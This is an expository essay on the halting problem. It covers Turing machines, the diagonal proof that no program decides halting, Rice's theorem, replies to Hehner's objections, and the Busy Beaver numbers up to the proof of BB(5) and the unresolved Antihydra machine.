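# The halting problem and the impossibility of a machine that answers every question truthfully

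## Machines, programs and yes-or-no questions

Some machines cannot exist, for different kinds of reasons. A perpetual motion machine would run for ever and do useful work without any supply of energy. Physicists rule it out because it conflicts with the first law of thermodynamics, which holds that energy can change form but never comes from nothing. That law rests on observation, and a world with different laws might contain such a machine, so Live Science's *Perpetual Motion Machines* is right to qualify its verdict with "to the best of our knowledge".

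Another impossible machine is a computer program that could examine any program and correctly determine whether it will ever stop running. Logicians call this task the halting problem. Such a program would help programmers, who often deal with programs that hang, but it cannot exist, because assuming that it does leads to a contradiction in a few lines of argument. The impossibility is logical rather than physical, like that of a largest whole number.

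An argument of that sort concerns programs, in an exact sense of the word. Whether it also applies to an unfamiliar kind of physical device, or to a machine that would answer every yes-or-no question truthfully, depends on what "program", "question" and "answer" mean, so those words need definitions first.

### Turing's machine

The exact sense of "program" goes back to *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) by the English mathematician Alan Turing. Turing started from a person calculating on squared paper and reduced the activity to its simplest operations. The resulting device has a tape, as long as the work requires, divided into squares that are each blank or hold one symbol from a finite set. At any moment the device scans a single square and is in one of a finite number of conditions, now called states. The state and the scanned symbol together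 determine whether the device prints or erases a symbol on that square, moves one square left or right, and passes into another state. A finite table lists all the cases. The American logician Alonzo Church introduced the name "Turing machine" a year later in a review (De Mol, 2018, *Turing Machines*).

A small example machine has two states, EVEN and ODD. It starts in EVEN on the leftmost of a row of strokes and determines whether the number of strokes is odd.

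| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN | stroke | move right | ODD |
| EVEN | blank | print N | stop |
| ODD | stroke | move right | EVEN |
| ODD | blank | print Y | stop |

On a tape with three strokes, the machine reads the first, moves right and enters ODD. At the second stroke it moves right and returns to EVEN, and at the third it moves right and enters ODD again. It then scans a blank square in state ODD, so it prints Y and stops, after four steps. Its state records only whether the count so far is even or odd, which is enough to answer this question.

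Changing one line can make the machine run forever on some inputs. Suppose that in state EVEN, on a blank square, the machine moves right and stays in EVEN instead of printing N. It behaves as before on three strokes, but on two strokes it keeps moving right along the blank tape and never stops.

### Programs as text

A table of rules is a text, so it can go onto a tape as the input of another machine. In Turing's code, the instruction "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2" becomes the string DADDCRDAA followed by a semicolon. DA stands for state 1, D alone for a blank, DC for the symbol 0, R for the move and DAA for state 2. Replacing each character, including the semicolon, with a digit gives 3133253117. Turing's first example, a machine with four such instructions that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, becomes a single number of 47 digits. So every machine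 has a number, one can list all machines in order of their numbers, and any question about machines is also a question about whole numbers.

The code also makes possible a universal machine, which has one fixed table but can do the work of any other machine. It starts with a description of some machine M on its tape. It then writes a series of snapshots of M's progress, each recording the symbols on M's tape, the square M is scanning and M's state. To produce the next snapshot, it finds the instruction in the description that matches the current state and symbol, then copies the snapshot with the changes that instruction requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) calls the universal machine a bare-bones logical model of almost every modern digital computer, with instructions and data in the same memory and a fixed mechanism that reads and carries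 out the instructions. A program can be given its own text as input, and the proof about halting depends on this.

### Questions in families

A decision problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, such as "is n odd?" for every whole number n, or "does program p stop on input x?" for every p and x. The problem is decidable if one program gives the right answer in finite time in every case. The two-state machine above shows that oddness is decidable.

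Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. A single question with a definite answer is trivially decidable, because either the program that always prints "yes" or the program that always prints "no" is correct. The definition requires only that a correct program exist, even if nobody knows which one it is. A family of questions is undecidable when no single method answers all of them correctly.

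There is also a halfway condition. A decision problem is semi-decidable if some program confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run for ever when the answer is "no". The altered stroke machine behaves in this way, since it prints Y for every odd row and never finishes with an even one. (Oddness is still decidable, because the unaltered machine does better.)

Halting is semi-decidable. A universal machine can run a program p on an input x and answer "yes" if p stops. If p never stops, the machine keeps running and can never answer "no", because a program that has run for a billion steps may still stop at the next one.

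Even so, some programs that run for ever are easy to spot. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, point out that an observer can recognise a repeating loop when it occurs, because a machine that returns to exactly the same state, tape and position will repeat the same steps for ever. Programs that neither stop nor repeat are harder to recognise. Hamkins and Nenu describe one that searches for pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, and prints a digit for each new pair. If the pairs ran out, the program would keep searching through larger numbers without ever printing again or repeating itself.

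No program can confirm every "no" answer to the halting problem, that is, every case in which a program runs for ever. If one could, anyone could run it alongside the program that confirms the "yes" answers, alternating one step of each, and one of them would eventually report. Any problem that is semi-decidable on both sides is therefore decidable. Since halting is not decidable, no such program exists.

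### What a person can work out by rule

All these definitions mention Turing machines, but according to the Church–Turing thesis, no other kind of recipe can compute more. The thesis was originally about people. When Turing wrote, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an effective method as a finite set of exact instructions that, if followed without error, produce the result in a finite number of steps. A person can follow them, at least in principle, with only pencil and paper and without insight or ingenuity. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can work out by such a method. Conversely, a person can work out whatever a Turing machine can compute by following the machine's table line by line.

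Turing argued for the thesis by asking what a human calculator can do in a single step. There can be only finitely many kinds of symbol, because with infinitely many, some would differ too little to tell apart. The calculator can also take in only a limited number of symbols at once. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number; one has to tick off the digits. The number of relevant states of mind must be finite too, or some would be so similar that the calculator would confuse them. For readers uneasy about states of mind, Turing showed that written notes could replace them. The calculator does one step at a sitting, then leaves a note explaining how to continue. A machine table can reproduce each such step.

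Church had reached his own definition of calculability through the lambda calculus, a formalism of repeated substitution, and Turing showed that the two definitions pick out the same functions. Later definitions have agreed as well. This agreement is weaker evidence for the thesis than it may seem, because equivalent definitions could all miss the same thing. The logician Georg Kreisel raised this problem when he asked what excludes a systematic error. Turing's direct analysis of how a person calculates is stronger evidence. Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's version.

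The thesis is not a theorem in the ordinary sense, since "without ingenuity" is not a mathematical term, and Turing described all arguments for it as "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The physical Church–Turing thesis is the separate claim that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine. It could be false even if the original thesis is true.

### Proofs that a program can check

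Turing and Church set out to answer a question about proof. A formal theory consists of a language with an exact grammar, a set of axioms that a program can recognise, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof in the theory is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. Checking a proof therefore takes no understanding of the subject, and a program can do it by comparing strings of symbols line by line.

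A program can list every provable statement of a theory by going through all finite texts in order of length, testing whether each is a proof, and printing the last line of each one that is. Gödel later defined a formal system as any mechanical procedure for producing formulas. This listing makes provability semi-decidable, like halting. Someone waiting for a statement to appear will eventually see it if it is provable, but will wait forever if it is not. Turing noted the exception. If a consistent theory proved, for each statement, either the statement or its negation, one of the two would eventually appear on the list, and waiting would settle every case.

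In 1928 the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"), which was to find a procedure that decides, in finitely many operations, whether a formula of first-order logic is universally valid. Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann had probably coined the name in 1921. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some" as applied to individual things. A formula is valid if it is true whatever its predicates mean and whatever things it is about, as "everything either is F or is not F" is. Church and Turing asked instead whether the formula is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* explains that both versions have the same answers because Gödel had shown that every valid formula is provable.

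Hilbert and Ackermann called it the main problem of mathematical logic and expected a solution. Behmann had spoken of a "philosophers' stone" that would let mathematicians hand the proving of theorems to labourers. But G. H. Hardy told an audience in Cambridge in 1928 that he expected no such system of rules, which he thought very fortunate, since mathematicians would otherwise have nothing left to do. John von Neumann also doubted that a procedure existed, but admitted that he had no idea how anyone would prove that there was none. In 1936 Church and, a few months later, Turing independently published proofs that no such procedure exists.

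### Who proved the halting result

Turing did not quite prove the halting problem undecidable in the same paper, though textbooks commonly say he did. Hamkins and Nenu collect eleven such attributions, one of them from Hamkins's own book, and observe that the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. Turing's machines are not supposed to stop, because they print the binary digits of a number and most numbers worth computing have infinitely many. He called a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many digits and "circular" if it prints only finitely many. The circular machines include those that get stuck because their table provides no next step, which is the closest Turing came to the idea of halting.

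Turing's first undecidability result is that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether it is circle-free. From this he derived that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether it ever prints the symbol 0. He then used the second result to prove that the Entscheidungsproblem is unsolvable. For each machine M, he constructed a logical formula that is provable exactly when M prints a 0 at some point. A procedure that decided provability would therefore also decide whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which is impossible.

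The circle-free problem is strictly harder than the halting problem, so its undecidability is the weaker result. The printing problem, however, is equivalent to the halting problem, because a method for either would give a method for the other. To turn a question about printing into one about halting, we can change the program so that it stops as soon as it prints a 0 and never stops otherwise. For the reverse direction, we can make the program print a special symbol just before it stops and at no other time.

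The familiar argument, in which a program receives its own code number as input, appears in Stephen Kleene's *Introduction to Metamathematics* of 1952. The phrase "halting problem" first appears in Martin Davis's *Computability and Unsolvability* of 1958, with its own proof. Davis defined a separate problem for each machine, which was to determine the starting positions from which that machine will stop. The modern version takes the machine itself as part of the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the problem to Davis, but Kleene's passage is earlier, and Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, also credits Kleene with the first mention and Davis with the phrase. Hamkins and Nenu say that Turing "essentially proved" the theorem, since the step from printing to halting requires no new idea.

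## Why no program decides halting for all programs

A halting decider would be a program H that takes two texts, a program p and an input x. It would always stop, and would output "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p runs forever on x. No single program does this for every pair of p and x.

### The proof

Suppose that someone has written H. A short program q can then use H as a subroutine. Its input is the text of some program p:

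```
q(p):
    if H(p, p) = "yes":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

The call H(p, p) determines whether p stops when given its own text as input. A program can take its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own source code. So q stops on p exactly when p does not stop on its own text.

Now run q on the text of q. It first calls H(q, q), and by assumption H returns one of two answers.

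- If H returns "yes", q enters the loop and never stops, so "yes" was wrong.
- If H returns "no", q stops at once, so "no" was wrong.

A halting decider is never wrong, so H is not one.

For any real program offered as a decider, the construction also produces a case where that program fails. One crude candidate simulates p on x for 1,000 steps, then outputs "yes" if p has stopped and "no" otherwise. When the program q built from this candidate runs on itself, it begins by simulating 1,000 steps of its own run. The simulation takes at least 1,000 steps, so q cannot have stopped within its first 1,000. The candidate therefore outputs "no", and q then stops. Raising the limit to a billion does not help, because q then takes longer too.

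A table can show the same proof. It lists all programs as p1, p2, p3 and so on, with S where a program stops on a given text and R where it runs forever. The entries here are invented.

| | text of p1 | text of p2 | text of p3 | text of p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | **S** | R | S | S |
| p2 | R | **R** | S | R |
| p3 | S | S | **S** | R |
| p4 | R | S | R | **R** |
| q | R | S | R | S |

The bold cells on the diagonal show what each program does with its own text, and the row for q reverses them. That row differs from the row for p1 in the first position, from the row for p2 in the second, and so on, so no program on the list behaves like q. But the list contains every program, and anyone who had H could write q in four lines, so H cannot exist. Logicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument. The German mathematician Georg Cantor made the method famous around 1890.

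### What the proof assumes

The proof has five premises, and every apparent way out drops at least one of them.

| Premise | A way out that drops it |
|---|---|
| H always answers | H stays silent or reports an error on awkward programs |
| H is never wrong | H makes good guesses |
| H covers all programs | H ignores programs that make use of H |
| H is itself a program of the class it judges | H runs in a stronger language or on a stronger device |
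| Programs of that class can copy their input, branch on an answer and loop | The language is too weak to express q |

Deciders that sometimes give no answer or a wrong one can exist, and some are useful. *The Halting Paradox* (Stoddart, 2019) describes one that handles only three programs: one that does nothing, one that loops, and one that calls the decider on itself and does the opposite of what the decider reports. When the third program calls the decider, the decider prints an error message instead of an answer. When called from anywhere else, it correctly reports that the third program does not stop.

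Other proposals restrict the programs that H has to decide. Yuan (2026), in *Paradoxes Are Not Contradictions*, calls Turing's proof flawed and wants to set aside "paradoxical" programs such as q before discussing deciders. But setting them aside doesn't contradict the theorem, which only excludes a decider for all programs. The restriction is also hard to apply. The computer scientist Eric Hehner specified a decider in *How to Compute Halting* (2016) that outputs "maybe" for any program that refers to it. A programmer could paste a disguised copy of the decider into q, with new variable names and no mention of the original. The decider then has to output "yes" or "no" for q, because q doesn't refer to it. The copy gives the same output and q does the opposite, so the decider's answer is wrong.

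*Generalizations of Rice's Theorem, Applicable to Executable and Non-Executable Formalisms* (Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff) uses three small languages to show what the last two premises in the table contribute. The simplest has assignments and if–else statements but no loops. All its programs stop, so a one-line program in the language can decide halting correctly by always outputting "yes". The next language adds a statement, "div", which makes a program hang. No program in this language decides halting for the language, but a program in a richer language can. That program replaces every "div" with an instruction to record "no", runs the altered program, which always finishes, and checks whether "no" was recorded.

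The richest of the three languages has "while" loops and can express everything a Turing machine can compute. It has no decider for its own programs either, and if the Church–Turing thesis is right, no language of executable programs is richer.

None of the five premises involves speed, memory or circuits. A faster computer runs both H and q faster, and q still does the opposite of what H predicts. Hamkins and Nenu note that the theorem holds for essentially any notion of computability, including register machines, flowcharts and machines with several tapes. A physical device that answered halting questions about ordinary programs would not contradict the theorem, but no program that could use the device could decide halting for all programs that could use it.

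### Languages in which every program stops

A language designer can avoid the halting problem by allowing only programs that always stop, and many proof-checking systems use such languages. But an interpreter for such a language cannot be written in the language itself, by another diagonal argument.

Suppose that it did, and that all outputs are whole numbers. The interpreter I takes the text of a program p and an input x, and returns whatever p returns on x. Then the language also contains this program:

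```
d(p):
    return I(p, p) + 1
```

The program d stops on every input, as every program in the language does. It returns I(d, d) + 1 when run on its own text. But I(d, d) is by definition the number that d returns on its own text, so that number would be one greater than itself.

In an ordinary programming language, the interpreter I and the program d both exist without contradiction because computing I(d, d) never finishes. The interpreter has to run d on d, which calls the interpreter on d and d again, and so on. If every program halted, there would be a contradiction, and Turing's universal machine could not exist.

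A programmer can write the missing interpreter in an ordinary language, and it stops on every valid program and input. So each of these safe languages leaves out some program that always stops. A post in *Agda in Agda*, a thread on the mailing list of the proof language Agda, points out that a hierarchy of such languages is still possible, where each can express an interpreter for the one below.

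An apparent exception is the self-interpreter that Brown and Palsberg (2016) built in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* for F-omega, a language in which every program stops. F-omega assigns a type to every expression and rejects any program whose types do not fit, which excludes the construction that the diagonal argument relies on. The classical theorem still holds. As Ding and Zhang state it in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, no total computable function (one defined for every input) is universal for all total computable functions. The obstacle also returns when programs are plain numbers without types. *fuelled self reducer* (2025) cites Bauer's theorem that no program in System T, another language in which every program stops, can take the code number of an arbitrary System T expression and return the code number of its fully evaluated form.

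### Reduction

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction. Problem A reduces to problem B if a program could decide A given correct answers to B. A decider for B would then give a decider for A, so if A is undecidable, B is too. To prove a new problem undecidable this way, one reduces a known undecidable problem to the new one, not the other way around.

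Stoddart gives a simple case. For any program p and input x, we can write a program that takes no input and runs p on x. This new program stops exactly when p stops on x, so the halting problem is undecidable even for programs without input.

Reduction also gives a second proof of the halting theorem, which Hehner (2016) sets out in *Diagonalize Then Reduce* in order to criticise. Let D be the function that assigns "red" to a program p if p, run on its own text, outputs "blue" and stops, and assigns "blue" to every other text. No program computes D, because any program that tried would give the wrong colour for its own text. With a halting decider, however, a program could easily compute D. It would first check whether p stops on its own text. If p does not stop, the answer is "blue". If p does stop, the program can safely run it to the end and use its output to determine the answer. So there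 is no halting decider. In this proof the contradiction comes from D, whose definition does not mention a decider.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability of halting to other properties of a program's behaviour, meaning which inputs it stops on and what it outputs. If a property depends only on behaviour, and at least one program has it and at least one lacks it, no program can decide which programs have it. The theorem does not cover "has more than 100 lines", which is easy to decide, because two programs can behave identically and differ in length.

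For an example, take the property of doubling every number. Given any p and x, write this program:

```
r(n):
    run p on x
    return 2 × n
```

If p stops on x, r doubles every number; otherwise, r never returns anything. A program that could recognise doubling programs could therefore decide halting.

The general proof uses two programs, "good", which has the property, and "bad", which lacks it. Given a program p and an input x, we write two new programs that both start by running p on x. One then continues as "good" and the other as "bad". If p stops on x, a decider for the property must give different answers for the two. If p does not stop on x, both hang on every input, so they behave the same and the decider must give the same answer for both. We can therefore tell whether p stops on x by comparing the decider's answers. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*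 (Brossard, 2026) uses such a pair, with a search for the solution of an equation in place of p.

Rice's theorem can look too strong because it rules out even checks that seem easy. Yuan's example is checking whether a program will ever crash with one particular, extremely long error message. Hardly any program does, yet the diagonal argument shows that no checker can be right about every program. Yuan takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the argument. But a checker that always answers "no" would be right about practically every program anyone has written and still be wrong about the few that do crash with that message.

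Hehner made a related complaint in *Observations on the Halting Problem* (2016). He made up a meaningless word, "calumation", and assumed only that some programs calumate and others do not. The usual argument then "proves" calumation uncomputable, and Hehner finds a proof about an undefined property suspicious. But the argument works only if calumation depends solely on a program's behaviour, so it would fail if "calumates" meant "has more than 100 lines". With that condition added, Hehner has restated Rice's theorem, which holds for every property that meets both conditions.

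### The objection that the specification is inconsistent

Hehner agrees that nobody can write the decider but disputes the reason. In *Epimenides, Gödel, Turing* (2016) he argues that the fault lies in the definition of halting itself. His example is a procedure called diag:

```
diag:
    if halts("diag"):
        run diag again
```

Here "halts" is only a specification, with no code. It returns true if the named procedure stops and false otherwise. If halts("diag") is true, diag calls itself forever. If it is false, diag stops. Both values are therefore wrong, and this contradiction arises without assuming that a program can compute "halts". Hehner concludes that the specification is inconsistent, like the sentence "This sentence is false", and so defines no function. In his view, only a well-defined function can be called uncomputable.

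Stoddart supports this with three programs. Skip does nothing, Loop runs forever, and S loops if H(S) is true and stops otherwise. The halting function should give true for Skip and false for Loop, but neither value is correct for S. Stoddart infers that neither S nor H exists even "as a conceptual object".

This argument is flawed because the halting function applies only to complete programs, and diag is incomplete until "halts" has some code. If that code always returns true, diag runs forever, and the correct value for diag is false. If the code always returns false, diag stops, and the correct value is true. If the code never returns, diag hangs, and the correct value is false. Each choice of code produces a different program, which either stops or does not, so the halting function has a definite value for each one. The code inside diag never returns that value. Stoddart cannot fill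 in the value for S because S stands for a different program with each choice of H.

Hehner defends his argument by saying that programmers routinely understand a call from its specification, without reading the code. They can do so when some code meets the specification, but it is disputed whether any code meets this one. In *Halting Still Standing* (2010), Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff found a similar gap in an earlier version of the argument, which tacitly assumes that the equation defining the contradictory procedure has a solution. The equation n = n + 1 also has no solution, but that does not make addition inconsistent. Hehner recalls in *History of my Problems with the Halting Problem* (2013) that he refereed their reply and recommended it for publication, although he did not think it had answered everything.

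Huizing and colleagues later considered languages for writing definitions that a computer need not be able to carry out. Such a language can define halting for ordinary programs: p stops on x if there is a finite sequence of states that starts with p and x, follows the rules at every step and ends in a stop. By the diagonal argument again, the language cannot define a function that separates halting from non-halting cases for all of its own definitions. This means that the function is outside the language, not that it is ill defined.

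Hehner's comparison with the village barber can be used against him. The barber is a man of the village who shaves all and only the village men who do not shave themselves. No such man can exist, but a list of the men who do not shave themselves involves no contradiction. The halting function corresponds to the list, and the decider corresponds to the barber.

Hehner has since moved closer to the standard view. On a web page titled *the Halting Problem*, he explains that in his more recent papers the inconsistency arises only when the decider belongs to the language it judges. *Diagonalize Then Reduce* describes the definition of the halting function as consistent and free of self-reference. He still suggests that a program in another language might succeed. He imagines a version of Pascal that allows underscores in names, with a decider called halts_. Ordinary Pascal procedures cannot contain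 that name, so they cannot call the decider, and diag seems impossible to write.

However, a Pascal procedure does not need to call halts_, because it can store the text of halts_ as data and interpret it. If halts_ returns an answer about the procedure after a million steps, the interpreter goes through the same steps and returns the same answer, and the procedure then does the opposite. Hehner replies that translation can change whether a program is correct. A program that prints its own name becomes wrong when someone renames it, and the question "Is this question in French?" has a different answer once translated into French. In *Objective and Subjective Specifications* (2018), he calls such tasks subjective because the correct result depends on who performs them. He favours the view that halting is one of them, for what he admits is a "weak reason". But whether p stops on x depends only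 on p and x, so the correct answer is the same in every language, and an interpreter preserves the answer that halts_ returns.

### The law of excluded middle

The reply to Hehner relies on every program either stopping or not stopping. This is an instance of the law of excluded middle, the principle that either a statement or its negation holds. Constructive mathematicians do not accept the law in general, and some doubt this instance of it. Their doubts do not affect the proof that there is no halting decider.

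The two cases in the diagonal proof concern the output of H, the supposed halting decider, which by definition outputs either "yes" or "no". The proof therefore does not need to assume that the self-referential program either halts or does not. Brossard claims that it does need this assumption, and so fails in intuitionistic logic, which does without the law of excluded middle.

The proof also works without splitting into cases. Let A be the statement "q stops on q". If H exists, A implies not-A, and not-A implies A. Supposing A gives not-A, which is a contradiction, and this proves not-A. But not-A implies A, so there is a contradiction even without supposing A, and H does not exist. No step assumes that A or not-A must hold. Yuan denies that the two implications amount to a contradiction, arguing that A and not-A never hold together, but this derivation produces both. The conclusion is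 also acceptable in intuitionistic logic, which allows a proof that something does not exist by deriving a contradiction from its existence.

Brossard also remarks that deriving a contradiction from the assumption of a decider is a constructive proof of undecidability. The paper's own proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. No program decides this for all such equations, but a halting decider would make it possible, since a program can search for a solution and stop when it finds one. The reduction is valid, but it does not avoid the diagonal argument, because Brossard takes the undecidability of the tenth problem from an existing library of computer-checked proofs, which derives it from the undecidability of halting.

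## Which halting questions can still be answered

A single halting question is always decidable, and so is any finite list of them. Three programs have eight possible sequences of answers, from "yes, yes, yes" to "no, no, no". If eight short programs each print a different sequence, one of them is right. Similarly, for a list of a million programs, some program looks up the right answers in a table, even if nobody knows which table is correct.

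These tables cannot be combined into a halting decider, because a program is a finite text and cannot contain an infinite table. There is also no program that, given any k, produces the correct table for the first k programs, because such a program would decide halting.

Such a table can contain very little information. For a million programs, we only need to know how many of them stop. If the number is 613,204, we can run all the programs side by side, one step of each in turn, until 613,204 have stopped. The others never will. A number up to a million takes 20 bits to write down, so 20 correct bits are enough to work out which of the million programs stop. But nobody can say in advance how long the last of the 613,204 will take.

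### Machines with limited memory

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, which no real computer has. If the memory is fixed and finite, halting is decidable.

Suppose a machine has five states and a tape of only ten squares, each holding 0 or 1, and running off the tape counts as stopping. Its state, its position and the contents of its tape determine everything it does next. There are 5 × 10 × 2^10 = 51,200 combinations of the three. If the machine is still running after 51,200 steps, it has been in at least one combination twice and will repeat the same steps forever. So to find out whether it ever stops, we only have to run it for 51,200 steps.

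A computer with b bits of memory in total and no outside input has 2^b possible states, so within 2^b steps it must either halt or repeat a state, and if it repeats one, it will loop forever. At a billion steps per second, running that many steps takes about four seconds for 32 bits (4.3 billion steps) and 40 trillion years for 100 bits. For one kilobyte, the number of steps has 2,467 digits. Many programs repeat a state much sooner, but the limit is too large to be useful for programs of ordinary size. The method also needs more memory than the machine it examines, because it has to store a copy of that machine's memory and count the steps.

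### The Busy Beaver numbers

A machine with an unlimited tape may never repeat itself, but there is still a number of steps after which a machine that hasn't stopped never will. This number comes from a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The game involves all Turing machines that have n states, use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start on a blank tape, meaning one full of 0s. Some of these machines run forever. BB(n), the n-th Busy Beaver number, is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before stopping.

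For two states, this machine is a winner:

| State | On 0 | On 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | stop |

One two-state machine starts in state A, writes four 1s and stops on its sixth step. Of the 6,561 two-state machines, none that stops takes longer, so BB(2) = 6. The other values mathematicians had found by 1983 are BB(1) = 1, BB(3) = 21 and BB(4) = 107.

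Anyone who knew BB(n), or any number above it, could decide whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for that many steps. A machine still running after that would have outlasted every n-state machine that halts, so it would never halt. But halting is undecidable even on a blank tape, so no program can compute an upper bound on BB(n) for every n.

Aaronson points out in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that although this argument prevents a computable function f from staying above BB forever, f might still overtake BB again and again. A second argument rules that out. Suppose a machine with c states computes f. A larger machine can write n on its tape, compute f(n), and then idle for more than f(n) steps before it stops. Writing n takes a number of states roughly proportional to the number of digits in n, so the larger machine has c states plus a small multiple of log n. This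 total is less than n for all large enough n, so BB(n) is eventually always greater than f(n), whichever computable function f is.

Each individual value is still an ordinary whole number, and some program prints BB(1000). What no program can do is compute BB(n) from n.

### Five states

The search for BB(5) began in earnest with a two-day competition in Dortmund in 1983, where the winning machine ran for 134,467 steps. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The next year Allen Brady, who had determined BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum.

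Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, report the proof that this value is 47,176,870. They worked together online in bbchallenge, a project Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most contributors had no academic post, and the one who released the complete proof in 2024 is known only as mxdys.

There are 21^10, or nearly 17 trillion, five-state tables, because each of the ten entries has 21 possibilities. Most of them don't need to be checked separately. The enumeration starts by running a machine with an empty table, and branches only when the machine reaches an empty entry, trying each possible instruction there. If the first instruction is "write 0, move right, stay in A", the machine moves right forever and never uses the other nine entries, so one case covers almost 800 billion tables. The enumeration also keeps only one table from each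 group that differs only in the names of the states, which leaves 181,385,789 machines.

Of these machines, 48,379,894 stop, as running them for long enough shows. The hard part was proving that the other 133,005,895 never stop. The project wrote programs that examine a machine and report "stops", "never stops" or "unknown". Such programs do not conflict with the halting theorem because they are allowed to answer "unknown".

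The most productive of these programs looks for loops. Some machines return to the same state, position and tape contents. Many more repeat the same steps further along the tape, like the altered stroke machine described earlier, which moves right over blank squares forever.

The other programs use a more general idea. To prove that a machine never stops, it is enough to find a set of situations that meets three conditions. The set contains the starting situation, every step from a situation in the set leads to another one in the set, and the machine stops in none of them. Take this three-state machine:

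| State | On 0 | On 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move left, go to B | move right, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | move left, stay in B |
| C | stop | move right, go to A |

After the first step, the 1s always form one unbroken block. In state A the machine is inside the block or on the first blank to its right, and in state B it is inside the block or on the first blank to its left. When B writes a 1 at the left end and moves right, it lands on another 1, so the machine is always inside the block when it enters C. From there it moves right and returns to A. These conditions remain true after every step, so C never reads a 0, which is the only way the machine can stop. The machine therefore runs forever, although it never repeats a configuration, since the block keeps growing.

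The project's programs search for such sets automatically. They usually use a set that is larger than the exact set of tapes the machine produces but easier to check. One version records only the few squares on each side of the machine and the short strings of symbols that can occur further out.

| Method | Machines shown to run forever |
|---|---|
| Loops | 126,994,099 |
| Closed sets of situations | 6,011,759 |
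| Reusing the proof for a nearly identical machine | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

None of the general methods worked on the last thirteen machines. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a loop, but only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps. Another, Skelet #17, needed a proof of almost 7,000 lines.

All this is written in Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in an exact language. Coq also runs the enumeration and the deciding programs, after checking proofs that those programs are correct. The run takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq only has to check that the theorem and its definitions, which fit in a 121-line file, are stated correctly. This is a stronger guarantee than the original proof for four states offered, because Brady examined the last cases by reading long printouts until he was satisfied that none of the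 machines would ever stop. The Coq proof also confirms his value for four states.

### Six states and the Antihydra

The five-state champion follows a simple rule, which Brubaker explains in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*. It starts with x = 0 and checks the remainder when x is divided by 3. If the remainder is 0, x becomes (5x + 18)/3. If it is 1, x becomes (5x + 22)/3. If it is 2, the machine stops. The sequence begins 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, and its fifteenth number, 12,284, is the first to leave a remainder of 2. From a typical starting number, the sequence reaches a remainder of 2 within about three numbers, so this machine runs unusually long.

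Six-state machines can do far more in each round than five-state machines. Shawn Ligocki, a long-time Busy Beaver researcher, explains in a comment on Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the five-state champion in effect multiplies in each round, while a six-state machine found in 2022 takes an exponential. The six-state record holder of June 2025 builds towers of exponents in each round. The resulting lower bound can be described with three towers of 2s, where each 2 is the exponent of the one below. The first tower has nine 2s, its value is the height of the second tower, and the second tower's value is the height of the third. BB(6) is larger than the value of the third tower.

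Nobody knows the exact value of BB(6). Of about 33 billion six-state machines in the enumeration, 1,303 were still undecided on 30 October 2026, or 608 if machines that behave equivalently count as one, according to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page. An informal count, which may include results that nobody has formally checked, puts the total number of undecided machines at 998.

One of these machines is Antihydra, which mxdys found in 2024. It starts with 8. If the current number x is even, the next is 3x/2; if x is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2. The machine stops if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones so far. Equivalently, it stops if a balance that starts at 0, gains 2 for every even number and loses 1 for every odd number ever falls below 0.

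| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 | 303 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 |

After ten numbers the balance is 11, so it would take twelve odd numbers in a row to stop the machine at once.

If odd and even were as random as coin flips, we could calculate the chance that the machine ever stops. Let q be the chance that the balance ever falls one below its current level. Half the time it does so on the next step. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must then fall three levels, with a chance of q^3. So q = 1/2 + q^3/2, and the relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A balance of 11 has to fall twelve levels for the machine to stop, with a chance of about 1 in 322. The balance tends to rise, so the chance shrinks as the machine runs. Blanchard and colleagues estimate it at 0.618 to the power of 1,073,720,885,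 which is a decimal point followed by more than 224 million zeros. Brubaker reports that researchers have followed the rule for more than 270 billion steps, and the odd and even counts remain nearly equal.

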